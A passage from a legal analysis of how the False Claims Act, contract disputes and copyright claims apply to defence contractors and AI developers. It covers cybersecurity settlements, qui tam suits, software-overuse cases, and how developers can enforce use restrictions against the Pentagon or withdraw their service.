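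But the Court also called the materiality standard "demanding". The government can't meet it just by labelling a requirement a condition of payment, and how it responds to breaches counts for more than the label. If the government usually refuses to pay when it learns of a certain kind of breach, the requirement probably matters to it. If it pays a claim in full despite actually knowing of the breach, that is "very strong evidence", according to the Court, that the requirement is not material.

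This could help many defence contractors. The Pentagon knows from its own audits and from reported scores that many of them don't fully comply, and it pays them anyway. A defendant can therefore argue that the Pentagon has never treated full compliance as essential. The Justice Department's best answer is that knowing many contractors fall short is different from knowing that the defendant does.

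Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, tried a version of this defence. It had told the government it did not meet every requirement, and agencies kept giving it contracts. In 2022 a federal judge in California still sent part of the case to a jury, because the two sides disputed whether Aerojet had disclosed how large the gaps were. The company settled on the second day of the trial. LOGZONE might have had a better argument about the invoices it sent after the Pentagon's own assessment, but it also settled.

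Under *Escobar*, the Act punishes concealment more reliably than it punishes weak security. If a contractor posts an honest score of 51 and the Pentagon pays, the contractor has a strong defence to a fraud claim because it disclosed its gaps, though it may still be in breach of contract. Posting a false 110 instead prevents the Pentagon from deciding whether those gaps matter.

### Relators and the challenge to their lawsuits

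The Pentagon rarely discovers a false score by itself, so the Act rewards private people who report one. Such a person, called a relator, can sue in the government's name. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the Justice Department investigates, and courts often extend this period, sometimes for years. The department can then take over the case or leave the relator to continue alone. A successful relator normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department takes over and 25% to 30% if it does not.

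These suits are increasingly common. Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) reports that relators filed a record 1,297 suits on all subjects in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. By April 2026, they had filed more than 780 in the next fiscal year, according to Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

Some judges think relators' suits are unconstitutional. In 2023 Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in a dissent that there were "substantial arguments" against letting private people represent the interests of the United States in court, and two other justices expressed interest in the question. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused her employer of defrauding Medicare, the federal health insurance programme. The judge reasoned that someone who prosecutes a case for the United States is a federal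 officer, whom the Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint, and that nobody had appointed Zafirov.

The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. It held that a relator is not an officer, because an officer holds a continuing position, while a relator's role lasts for one case, pays only if the case succeeds and cannot pass to a successor. The court sent two other objections back to the Florida court without ruling on them: that relators exercise executive power which belongs to the president alone, and that the president has too little control over them.

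Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reports that every federal appeals court to consider the matter has upheld the constitutionality of suits by relators, private parties who sue on the government's behalf. Two Fifth Circuit judges have nevertheless urged their court to reconsider, and a drug company's appeal against a $1.64 billion judgment is pending in the Third Circuit. The firm expects the question to reach the Supreme Court. Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge* suggests that agreement among the appeals courts may make this less likely. For now, relators can sue anywhere in the United States.

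If the Supreme Court ended these suits, the Justice Department could still bring its own. Employees could still send it tips, but they would lose the right to continue a case that the department declined, and Congress would have to find another way to reward them.

### The cybersecurity settlements

The Justice Department launched its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in October 2021 to use the Act against contractors that misrepresent their security (Arnold & Porter, *You Heard It Here First*, 2025). The table lists ten settlements since then that involve defence contracts, besides LOGZONE's. The years run from the first alleged breach to the settlement.

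| Defendant and date | Amount | Alleged conduct | Years | What started the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, July 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance in federal contracts | At least 7 | Relator |
| Penn State, October 2024 | $1.25 million | Left controls out and misstated when it would install them | 7 | Relator |
| MORSECORP, March 2025 | $4.6 million | Inflated its score, lacked controls and used unapproved email services | 7 | Relator |
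| Raytheon and Nightwing, May 2025 | $8.4 million | Ran a development network without required controls | 10 | Relator |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant, July 2025 | $1.75 million | Lacked controls under an Air Force contract | 7½ | Self-disclosure |
| Georgia Tech, September 2025 | $875,000 | Ran a lab without antivirus tools and reported a false score | At least 5½ | Two relators |
| Swiss Automation, December 2025 | $421,234 | Failed to protect drawings of parts | Unclear | Relator |
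| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | $2.04 million | Lacked controls on one network | 6½ | Relator |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, November 2026 | $13 million | Stored sensitive data in the cloud without safeguards and lacked security plans | 8 to 9 | Relator |
| Johnson Controls, November 2026 | $5 million | Lacked security measures under contracts for building systems | 9 | Relator |

No court reached a final judgment in any of these cases, so the middle columns give what the government or a relator alleged.

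Relators started nine of the ten cases, and most had held jobs where they would see the problem. Brian Markus, who filed and litigated the Aerojet case, according to HSToday, had been the company's senior director of cybersecurity. Penn State's relator had been chief information officer of a university laboratory that did defence research, and Georgia Tech's two relators had worked on its cybersecurity team. A former director of engineering sued Raytheon, according to Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Reinforces the Enforcement Trend* (2025). *NIST SP Standards Strike Again* (Lollar, 2025) reports that Swiss Automation's relator, a former quality-control manager, received $65,000.

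Whistleblowers' rewards were larger in the larger cases. Philip Root, ILC Dover's former director of cybersecurity, will receive $2.35 million, according to Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government over allegedly failing to meet*. The Honeywell whistleblower will receive $375,823, according to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026). Each reward is about 18% of the settlement. AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026) reports a reward of $850,000, or 17%, for the whistleblower in that case. Markus received about 29% because the government had left him to pursue the Aerojet case himself.

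The one exception in the table began when a company reported itself. The Justice Department credited Aero Turbine and its owner, the investment firm Gallant, for cooperating (*California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*). A company that expects an employee to sue has a reason to report itself first, so relators may have prompted more compliance than the lawsuits alone show.

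Much of the delay came before anyone sued, so a faster Justice Department would have shortened these cases by less than half. The conduct in Raytheon's case began in 2015, Claims Journal (2025) reports. The relator filed suit in August 2021, about six years later, and the case settled less than four years after that. MORSECORP's alleged violations began in January 2018, and its whistleblower raised concerns in January 2023, according to SecurityWeek. The complaint thus came after five years, and the case ended a little over two years later.

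The headline of Whistleblower Law Collaborative's *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million to Settle Cybersecurity* (2026) calls the $13 million settlement a record, but the firm represents Root. Smoak (2026), in *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M to Settle Whistleblower-Originated*, more narrowly calls it the largest reported cybersecurity settlement of the past two years. Starks calls it only one of the bigger ones.

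Even the narrower claim is probably wrong. In July 2025 Hill ASC, an IT contractor, agreed to pay at least $14.75 million, partly over allegations that it had billed agencies for cybersecurity services that GSA had not approved it to sell. The Justice Department seems to have counted this as a cybersecurity settlement, although the case also concerned unqualified staff. Data Protection Report's *The DOJ's Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative Lives On* (2026) puts the department's total for fiscal 2025 at $52 million from nine settlements. The other eight known settlements add up to about $38 million, and Hill's payment makes up the difference. ILC Dover's settlement is the largest in the table, and probably the largest over the security of a defence contractor's own network.

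### How often a breach leads to a settlement

A rough enforcement rate is the number of settlements divided by the number of contractors that broke the rule. There have been at least eleven defence settlements, including LOGZONE's, in a little over five years.

The number of violators is much less certain. The roughly 80,000 companies with sensitive information that would have needed an outside CMMC assessment are a reasonable count of those for which the security clause has practical consequences. The inspector general's 2019 audit can't supply a failure rate, so assume, cautiously, that half of the 80,000 fell short:

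11 ÷ (80,000 × 0.5) = 0.0275%, or about one settlement for every 3,600 non-compliant contractors.

Other assumptions change the figure a good deal.

| Contractors counted | Share assumed non-compliant | Settlements |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 with sensitive information | All | 1 in 7,300 |
| 80,000 with sensitive information | Half | 1 in 3,600 |
| 12,075 with contracts of at least $1 million in 2019 | Half | 1 in 550 |

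The last row is too generous to the government, because the eleven settlements include small suppliers that may not have been among the 12,075.

The estimate has other weaknesses. It counts every company with a gap as a violator, but the Act applies only to those that knew, or recklessly avoided knowing, that they were making a false statement. If one violator in ten met that test, the middle row would become about one in 360. Relators' suits also stay secret for years, so some cases that will eventually settle are not yet public. If there were four such cases for every one that has settled, the middle row would become about one in 730. The figures also omit companies that fix their networks after a warning from their lawyers.

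Even with these corrections, settlements are rare. The eleven companies paid about $46.8 million over five years. Spread over 40,000 non-compliant contractors, that is roughly $1,200 each, less than the Pentagon's lowest cost estimate for one CMMC assessment. But few contractors face the average risk. Four companies paid about three quarters of the money, and a large company whose security director keeps records and has a grievance is in much more danger than a machine shop with no security staff.

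### Whether the settlements deter

The argument that the Act deters false compliance statements rests on its large penalties and the rewards for insiders who report violations. A contractor can keep auditors out of its building for years, but some of its employees will know whether it has installed or neglected its security controls, and any of them could earn a large reward for reporting a false statement. Enforcement is also growing. ComplexDiscovery's *The DOJ's Cyber FCA Playbook Is Working as Enforcement Triples* counts fifteen cybersecurity settlements of all kinds under the initiative, nine of them in fiscal 2025. The department has pursued small companies as well as large ones. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor, Signals Increased FCA Scrutiny* interprets the LOGZONE case as a warning that having a small contract doesn't protect a company from enforcement.

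ILC Dover's history is mixed evidence on whether the threat of liability makes contractors comply. The company allegedly broke its security requirements from 2018 to 2024, when the clause was in its contracts and the Act already applied. Ingersoll Rand bought it in June 2024, and a spokesperson told Starks that it complied by October. If that is right, the threat of liability may have persuaded the new owner to fix the problems within four months, though it had not persuaded the previous owner to fix them in the years before the sale.

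The average self-reported score of 51 also fits a mixed verdict on the Act. The average would be near 110 if contractors feared the Act enough to install every control, and contractors with no fear of it could claim 110 without doing the work, as LOGZONE did. The lower average suggests that many now prefer to admit their gaps, which is safer under *Escobar*, but fear of outside assessments may explain the figure just as well.

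The record is therefore better evidence that the Act discourages lying than that it makes contractors comply. Even this modest effect depends on insiders to report the lie, on penalties that can exceed the contractor's revenue, and on a Justice Department that wants to enforce the promise.

### Who can be sued

The Act covers those who make false claims for federal money and those who cause someone else to make them. An integrator that sells an AI platform to the army sends invoices, so a knowing misstatement about its security can make it liable. A developer further down the chain may still be liable even if it sends the army no invoices. The Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234 to Resolve Alleged False* describes allegations that Swiss Automation, which sold parts to the Pentagon's main contractors, caused false claims.

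An AI developer could end up in the same position through the attestations that GSA's AI clause uses. Suppose the developer assures an integrator that the developer's staff can't read an agency's requests, although it knows they can. The integrator passes this assurance on to the agency and bills it. The integrator may have acted honestly and owe nothing under the Act, while the developer is liable for making the integrator's invoices false.

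A developer could face liability for secretly enforcing its use restrictions. It might agree to allow any lawful use, leave a hidden classifier running that blocks lawful surveillance requests, and bill the agency for the service it had promised. The government could then argue that those invoices were false. A developer that discloses its refusals before the agency signs is much safer, because the government will struggle to show that the refusals were material if the agency knew about them and paid anyway.

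The government has recently applied the Act to contract terms unrelated to cybersecurity. In April 2026 IBM agreed to pay about $17 million, without admitting liability, over allegations that its diversity practices broke anti-discrimination requirements in its federal contracts. Gibson Dunn writes that the administration is using the Act to pursue "its policy and political goals". A developer in a dispute with the government would therefore have to be especially careful about every statement it attaches to an invoice.

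The agency runs no comparable risk, because it is the customer and pays the invoices. Suppose the army analyst uses letters from the public to build files on the people who wrote them, and the army knowingly signs a false yearly statement that nobody used the model for this purpose. The army would be lying to the developer, but it would not be making a false claim for government money.

A relator could not sue the army for it either. In *Galvan v. Federal Prison Industries* (1999), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Act does not waive the federal government's immunity from suit. Damages would be pointless anyway, because the Treasury would be paying itself. Individual officials can be liable if they help a contractor defraud the government, but an analyst who misuses a model has not done that. The Act also bars members of the armed forces from suing one another as relators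 over their military service.

A relator might try to get around this by suing the integrator, which does claim federal money. Suppose the integrator told the army that its platform blocked every use the developer had forbidden, and an employee knew that it didn't. If army officials ordered the forbidden searches themselves, however, the army kept paying despite knowing that the platform allowed them, so the false statement would look immaterial under *Escobar*.

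The government could also end the case by asking the court to dismiss it over the relator's objection. The Supreme Court has told judges to grant such requests in all but the most exceptional cases. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, a suit about the clinical trials of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The government had argued, among other things, that the relator's claims conflicted with federal public-health policy (Willett 2026). The Justice Department could make a similar argument against a suit that exposed a surveillance programme the Pentagon wanted to keep.

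## What a developer can claim in court when the government breaks a term

A developer that wants a remedy against an agency has to sue for breach of the term, because the False Claims Act gives it none. How it can sue depends on whether it has a FAR contract, an other transaction (OT) agreement, or only an agreement with an integrator.

### A claim under a FAR contract

Suppose the army office's FAR contract includes the developer's ban on building files on people who write to the office, and the developer learns that the office has built them anyway. The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 sets out the steps for bringing a contract claim.

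1. The developer sends a written claim to the contracting officer within six years. If it asks for more than $100,000, it must also certify the claim, as SamSearch's *FAR 52.233-1* explains.
2. The contracting officer issues a written decision. On a large claim, the officer has 60 days to decide or to name a date for deciding. If the officer misses the deadline, the developer can treat the silence as a refusal.
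3. The developer can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States, within 12 months.
4. Either side can take the result to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

An official of the agency that the developer is accusing makes the first decision on the claim. The government's 2025 overhaul of the FAR kept this arrangement. The model text that the Department of Energy (2025) published still has sections on the contractor's claim, the contracting officer's decision and the duty to continue performance.

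Under that duty, the contractor normally has to keep working during the dispute and comply with the contracting officer's decision. Mondaq notes that this applies to commercial products too. If the officer decides that the files are allowed, the developer has to keep supplying the model that the office uses to make them. According to Cohen Seglias' *Duty to Diligently Proceed with Performance*, refusing the officer's directives during a dispute generally counts legally as abandoning or repudiating the contract.

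The duty to keep performing during a dispute may not cover every claim. The basic clause covers disputes "arising under" the contract, which the FAR's definition, in CustomsMobile's *33.213 Obligation to continue performance*, limits to claims for which another clause provides the relief. If a contract bans surveillance but provides no remedy for a violation, the developer could argue that its claim only "relates to" the contract and that it has no duty to continue. An agency can prevent this argument by using an alternative clause that covers both kinds of claim. NASA's *1833.215 Contract clause* requires that version whenever continued performance is vital to national security, and a Pentagon contracting officer would have the same reason to choose it.

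A developer that wins will usually get money. Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, and Congress has consented to contract suits mainly for damages. The boards can't order an agency to stop doing something, and the Court of Federal Claims generally can't either in a contract case. District courts can issue injunctions against agencies, but appeals courts have generally not let companies use those injunctions to make the government perform a contract. The injunction Anthropic won in 2026 concerned the government's measures against the company, not a forbidden use of Claude.

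The Court of Federal Claims can issue injunctions in bid protests, which challenge how an agency awards a contract. Bid protests don't cover how the agency later uses what it bought, and a developer may not have the right to bring one. In August 2025, the full Federal Circuit ruled that the AI developer Percipient.ai lacked standing to protest an intelligence agency's refusal to consider its product, according to Bloomberg Law's *Percipient.ai’s Software Protest Blocked by Full Fed. Cir* (2025).

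A developer can also ask for an interpretation of the contract instead of money. If the contracting officer says the ban doesn't cover the files, a board or the Court of Federal Claims can declare that it does. This may be the most useful remedy for a use restriction, because the developer doesn't have to put a price on the harm and an agency would find it awkward to ignore a ruling. But the court can decline to declare this if it thinks damages are adequate, and the ruling would come long after the analyst made the files. Tillipman describes enforcement under the Act as "primarily reactive, not preventive".

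### Disputes under an OT or through an integrator

A developer with an OT has none of these procedures by default. The Pentagon's guide states that the Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to OTs, as Tillipman points out. The parties can copy the Act's procedures into their agreement, name an outside arbitrator, or send disputes to a senior Pentagon official whose decision is final, in which case the Pentagon would judge its own conduct. If the agreement doesn't mention disputes, the developer can try to sue for breach in the Court of Federal Claims, though it may first have to persuade the court that an OT is a kind of contract the court can hear claims about.

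OpenAI didn't say in its February announcement whether it had signed an OT, a FAR contract, or an agreement with an integrator. It also hasn't disclosed any terms covering notice, the government's chance to correct a breach, or disputes, so outsiders can't tell who would hear its complaint.

A developer that sells only through an integrator has no contract with the government, so it can't file its own claim under the Act and has to ask the integrator to file one for it. Miller & Chevalier's *No Free License* describes a case in which this worked. The Small Business Administration had a licence to run Software AG's product on 48 processor cores but ran it on 128. Nobody noticed for years, because the agency never sent the usage reports the contract required and the reseller, immixTechnology, never requested them. When the overuse came to light, the reseller filed a claim for Software AG. A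 board awarded $674,184 for the 80 extra cores, or about $8,400 each, and $350,000 for related costs. The reseller had wanted the board to use a price-list rate of about $93,000 a core.

Another integrator might refuse to accuse its own customer. Even if it were willing, under *Severin v. United States* (1943) a contractor can generally recover a supplier's loss only if the contractor would have to compensate the supplier for it. Many commercial agreements exclude liability for what customers do, which could defeat the claim.

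The developer can also sue the integrator in an ordinary court, if the integrator promised that nobody would use the model for a banned purpose. A judge there could in principle order the integrator to stop supplying the model for that purpose, which is more than the developer could get against the agency. But if the integrator promised only to pass the ban on, and did so, it has kept its promise.

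### Suing for copyright infringement without a contract

A software company can sue the government for copyright infringement even if the two have no contract. Bitmanagement, a German maker of 3D graphics software, did so after selling to the Navy through a reseller. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit explained that breaking a licence term counts as infringement only if the term is a condition, meaning that the customer has permission to copy the software only if it complies. If the term is only a promise, which lawyers call a covenant, the owner has to sue for breach of contract. Courts presume that a term is a covenant unless the parties clearly intended a condition.

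A developer could try to use this rule by licensing its model only for uses that comply with its policy. But in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the federal appeals court for the western states held that breaking a license condition infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies. A ban on surveillance doesn't restrict copying, and an analyst who sends a request to a model on the developer's server doesn't copy the model.

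The copyright argument is a little better when the government holds its own copy, because running a program puts a temporary copy in the computer's memory. But in a case about the Defense Department's use of 4DD's software, the judge valued such copies at zero. Whether copyright protects a model's weights is also unsettled.

Even a successful copyright claim wouldn't stop the use. The statute that permits these suits allows only compensation, and if a contractor infringes with the government's authorisation, the developer can sue only the United States for that infringement. In *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit described what the government takes in such cases as "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license", which means the government can use the work without permission as long as it pays afterwards.

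### Three vendors that sued over excess use

There seems to be no published case in which a vendor sued the US government for using software for a forbidden purpose. In the closest cases, vendors sued because government customers made more copies than they had paid for.

| Vendor and customer | Excess use, alleged or found | How the vendor learned of it | Claimed | Obtained | Time from lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
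| Bitmanagement, Navy | Copies on 429,567 computers without a working limit on users | The Navy told it about the deployment | $85.9 million | $154,400 plus delay costs | 8½ years |
| Apptricity, Army | About 100 servers and 9,000 devices | An Army official's public remark | $180 million to $250 million, in differing reports | $50 million | 21 months |
| 4DD, Defense Department | 290,334 processor cores and 171,421 user seats | Usage records that the government supplied, then evidence in the lawsuit | More than $5 billion | $12.7 million, which an appeals court partly vacated | 11 years so far |

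All three vendors depended on information from the government. An AI developer without access to the logs would too, and an agency has less reason to mention a surveillance programme than a popular piece of software.

Bitmanagement let the Navy install its program widely on the understanding that a tracking tool would limit how many people used it at once. The Navy began installing the program across its network in 2013, but the tool didn't track part of it. The company lost at trial in 2019 because the judge found that its emails encouraging the wide deployment amounted to an implied licence. It won on liability on appeal in 2021 because using the tracking tool was a condition of that licence, and the Navy hadn't met it.

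The company was then awarded $154,400, less than 0.2% of its claim. The trial judge asked what the two sides would have agreed if, in 2013, they had negotiated a licence for the Navy's actual use. He settled on 597 individual users at $200 each and 100 shared licences at $350 each. The Navy had usage logs for only two of the three years, so he used the highest yearly figure on record, 224 users, for the third.

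Judging by the emails, an AI developer's engineers who help an agency with a use they know the contract forbids may give the agency an argument that the company permitted it. Miller & Chevalier advise software companies to avoid conduct that could create an implied licence in this way.

Apptricity recovered a much larger share of its claim. Its logistics software tracked Army equipment and troops, and the Army had bought licences for a few servers at $1.35 million each, according to Managing IP's *US government pays $50 million settlement for pirated software*. In 2009 an Army programme director said publicly that thousands of devices had the software, far more than the company had sold licences for. The company sued in February 2012 and settled for $50 million in November 2013. Fox News reported a claim of $180 million, Time $224 million and Managing IP $250 million, so the settlement was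 worth between a fifth and just over a quarter of the claim.

The clear price probably helped, since 100 servers alone would have cost $135 million at the 2004 rate. The Army also wanted to keep using the software, and Computerworld reported that the settlement included licences for that, so part of the $50 million in effect paid for future use. An agency that has misused an AI model may also want to keep using it, but a developer that settled on similar terms would be selling permission for the use it wanted to prevent.

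4DD's case is the best available evidence on how a government customer reports its own breach. The company made software that combined health records from different databases. In 2013 it licensed 64 cores and 50 user seats to the Defense Department and allowed one backup copy. According to the Court of Federal Claims' *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2023), the department couldn't use the software's normal tracking feature because it posed a security risk to government networks. The company therefore had to rely on the government's honesty.

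The official responsible for counting licences never looked at the online portal that 4DD had built for the purpose. She asked a colleague whether he needed more licences and assumed that he was under the limit. 4DD noticed in early 2014 that the government had exceeded its licence, but waited until August to request payment for an estimated 68 extra cores. While the two sides were working out how many copies existed, the colleague ordered the deletion of the copies at a government test centre. The official then gave 4DD a figure of 64 cores for the centre, which she later admitted was a placeholder not based on any data.

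The parties settled on 168 excess cores, and the government paid about $1.7 million. 4DD sued in August 2015, learned of the deletions through the lawsuit, and proved an excess of 290,334 cores, about 1,700 times the agreed figure. This is a single case, and it reached court partly because the government behaved so badly. But officials only had to count copies of a program, which is far easier than learning what thousands of people used an AI model for.

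The judge ordered the government to pay about $1.1 million for destroying evidence. On the infringement itself, he reasoned that 4DD would have been in a weak position in a negotiation, because its product had no established profitability, had given the government little value and had a cheaper rival. In July 2026, the Federal Circuit approved this general method in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* but sent the case back because the judge had made two errors. He had counted the project's later cancellation against 4DD, though nobody could have foreseen it. He had also awarded $150,000 for some copies based on the penalty for wilful infringement between private parties, but the government owes only compensation, however deliberate the infringement.

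Wiley's *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) notes that the new calculation could increase the award substantially or leave it much the same. Lyskawa's *Contractor Seeks Redo After Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Award* (2026) reports that 4DD has since asked the full appeals court to reconsider.

Other vendors may have noticed overuse and kept quiet. Breaking Defense (2013) called the reluctance to complain understandable when the Pentagon is a company's only customer. A large AI developer has many other customers, so it risks less by suing, although it may still want the next government contract.

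### Proving and pricing a forbidden purpose

If a buyer makes unlicensed copies of a program, somebody can check which computers have it, count the copies, and multiply by a price to calculate damages. There is no similar calculation when a buyer uses a model for a forbidden purpose. The breach may also be hard to prove, because the model's logs may not show what an analyst was trying to do or whether a person made the decision to kill.

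A lawsuit would let the developer investigate a suspected breach by demanding the office's documents and questioning the analyst under oath. If officials had destroyed records to hide a breach, the judge could assume that the records supported the developer. 4DD's count rose from 68 cores to 290,334 partly through such means. But the developer must already know enough to bring a claim, and a court usually won't punish an agency for routinely deleting old logs before the agency had reason to expect a dispute.

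The developer would then have to show what it lost. Contract damages are meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. The army office paid for every request it sent, including the ones that produced files on letter writers. The people in those files were harmed, but the developer has no direct financial loss to claim. It might lose employees or customers when the breach became public, but it would have to prove that the breach caused those losses and that they were foreseeable. Courts often reject claims for lost reputation as too speculative.

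In a copyright case, a judge would probably again set the award by imagining a negotiation between the developer and the government. The developer would say that it would not have sold permission for mass surveillance at any price. But the judge would have to assume a willing seller and a willing buyer, and so would set a fee for a use the developer had banned. A leading AI developer would have a stronger position in that negotiation than Bitmanagement, whose revenue was halving every year. The government could reply that a competitor was offering a similar model for any lawful use. In 4DD's case, the Federal Circuit let the judge consider a rival product that could do only some of the same things.

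Tillipman argues in Washington Technology that a clause that merely repeats existing law can still matter despite these obstacles, because what a restriction covers is a separate question from who can enforce it. The letter writers have Fourth Amendment rights, but they probably don't know that the files exist. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted their communications or was certain to. The developer may know about the government's use, and if it sues over its own agreement, a judge may have to decide whether that use was lawful. Such a ruling could matter more than the damages, particularly if no court has reviewed the programme.

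### The government's power to change or end the contract

A private customer that breaks a contract may owe the seller the profit the seller would have made over the rest of the contract. The government can limit what it owes because its standard contracts let it "terminate for convenience", or end the contract whenever that suits its interests. It then pays for work done and some closing costs, but not for expected profit on future work. A developer with a contract worth up to $200 million could therefore not expect a court to award it the unspent part.

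In many FAR contracts, the contracting officer can also order changes to the work without the contractor's consent. But the standard terms for commercial products require both sides to agree to a change in writing, so an agency that bought a model on those terms can't delete a use restriction on its own. It can still end the contract and buy from a company without that restriction, and a judge may then see no point in declaring what the old contract meant.

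### When the evidence is a state secret

The army office's letters are unclassified, so the developer could at least submit them as evidence. Courts can also hear some classified evidence in closed sessions with lawyers who have security clearances. But if the government persuades a judge that a case would expose military or intelligence secrets, the state secrets privilege lets it withhold the evidence, even if the other side can't win without it.

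The leading contract case is *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011). In 1991 the Navy cancelled a $4.8 billion contract for the A-12, a stealth aircraft, because the two companies building it had fallen behind schedule. The companies replied that the government had caused the delay by failing to share what it knew about stealth technology. The courts couldn't examine that defence without risking the disclosure of military secrets. The government wanted $1.35 billion back, and the companies wanted about $1.2 billion more. The Supreme Court left both sides where they were when they filed suit, so the companies kept the money they had received but got no more. The parties settled in 2014.

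The Court treated this as a risk that both sides accepted when they signed the contract. The result in that case was fairly even because each side wanted money from the other. In a dispute over a use restriction, the result would favor the government. The developer would keep its fees, but the Pentagon would already have used the model and would owe nothing more.

The head of the department that controls the information has to invoke the state secrets privilege personally, and a judge decides whether to accept the claim. In a lawsuit over a classified Pentagon programme, the defense secretary would therefore decide whether to ask the court to exclude evidence that the Pentagon had broken its promise.

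## Whether a developer can stop a forbidden use by withdrawing its service

Instead of suing, a developer can stop serving the agency. It doesn't need a judge to do this, and nobody has to put a price on the harm. A developer that learns the army office has built files on letter writers could in principle cut off service the same day, as long as it still controls something the office needs.

### Three ways to withdraw

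A developer can end the contract only if it has the right to. OpenAI was too confident when it wrote that it could terminate its Pentagon agreement if the government violated the terms, "as with any contract". A company that stops performing a FAR contract may itself be in breach, because it has a duty to keep performing. Under an OT, as Tillipman explains, the parties have only the termination rights they negotiated, and OpenAI hasn't published such a clause. A developer that sells through an integrator can end only its agreement with the integrator, which may also supply the model to many offices that did nothing wrong.

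A developer can also disable accounts if it controls the servers or the logins. On its own cloud, it could block one army office in minutes and leave the rest of the army working. On a classified network, it would have to rely on cleared staff to disable the accounts, and the government controls their access. The contract should give the developer a right to suspend service, or the agency will call the suspension a breach.

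The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model that is running on Pentagon systems. The government version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the scoring tool can't block anything.

The third option is to withhold the next model. Anthropic has to train and deliver each replacement for Claude, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it before anyone uses it. Unless Anthropic had promised upgrades, it could withhold the new model without changing the old one. This would soon affect an agency that wants the best available model, but it might not affect an office that only turns letters into files, because the model it already has is good enough.

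None of these steps reverses what the agency has done. Tillipman points out that the conduct has already occurred by the time a company terminates the contract. The army office would still have its files and could search them with other software. Ending the whole contract would also take the model away from people who were using it properly, which gives the developer a reason to hesitate.

### Microsoft and Israel's defence ministry

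Microsoft has penalised part of a foreign military by withdrawing service. Its standard terms, which bound Israel's defence ministry like any other customer, prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

In February 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation into the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's products, according to The New Arab, and employees protested against the company's work for Israel. Microsoft hired an outside firm, interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. In May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken its terms. It also said it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud that other companies supplied.

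On 6 August, less than twelve weeks later, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast quantities of Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Human Rights Watch (2025) summarises the findings and publishes a joint letter to Microsoft from several rights groups. Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, this time led by a law firm.

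On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. The reviewers had searched Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. They had not opened the ministry's files, because Microsoft doesn't read customers' content in this kind of investigation. They found evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's account. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its privacy commitments.

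Microsoft presumably had some of these records in May, but a storage bill shows only that a customer is storing a lot of data. The bill became evidence of a forbidden use after the Guardian's sources explained what the data was.

Microsoft disabled only particular subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's questions. The unit had 50 days between the article and Microsoft's announcement to copy its data elsewhere. If it did, Microsoft's withdrawal did not end the surveillance.

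### NSO Group's spyware contracts

NSO Group, an Israeli company, licenses spyware called Pegasus to governments, which use it to extract data from people's phones. Its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) counts 60 customers in 40 countries and reprints part of the standard contract. Customers promise to use the system only to prevent and investigate serious crime and terrorism. The contract defines those crimes, and its definitions prevail if the customer's law differs materially. A government therefore can't widen its permission by changing its law, whereas the Pentagon may be able to under OpenAI's clauses.

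Customers must also tell NSO immediately about possible misuse. Their systems keep tamper-proof logs, which customers must produce if NSO investigates. NSO suspends any customer that refuses to cooperate. No AI developer is known to have obtained such strong terms from the Pentagon.

Yet NSO rarely discovered misuse by itself. It can't see whom its customers are targeting unless they give it access. In 2020 it looked into 12 allegations of misuse, and all but one followed complaints from outside whistleblowers or reports by the media and campaign groups. It dropped seven because it had too little information or its product was clearly not involved. Of the five it investigated fully, one ended in termination, two led to extra safeguards, and two were still open when it published the figures. In the termination case, NSO reviewed extensive data and concluded that the customer had targeted a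 protected person. Its right to the logs probably helped there, but only after someone had raised a concern.

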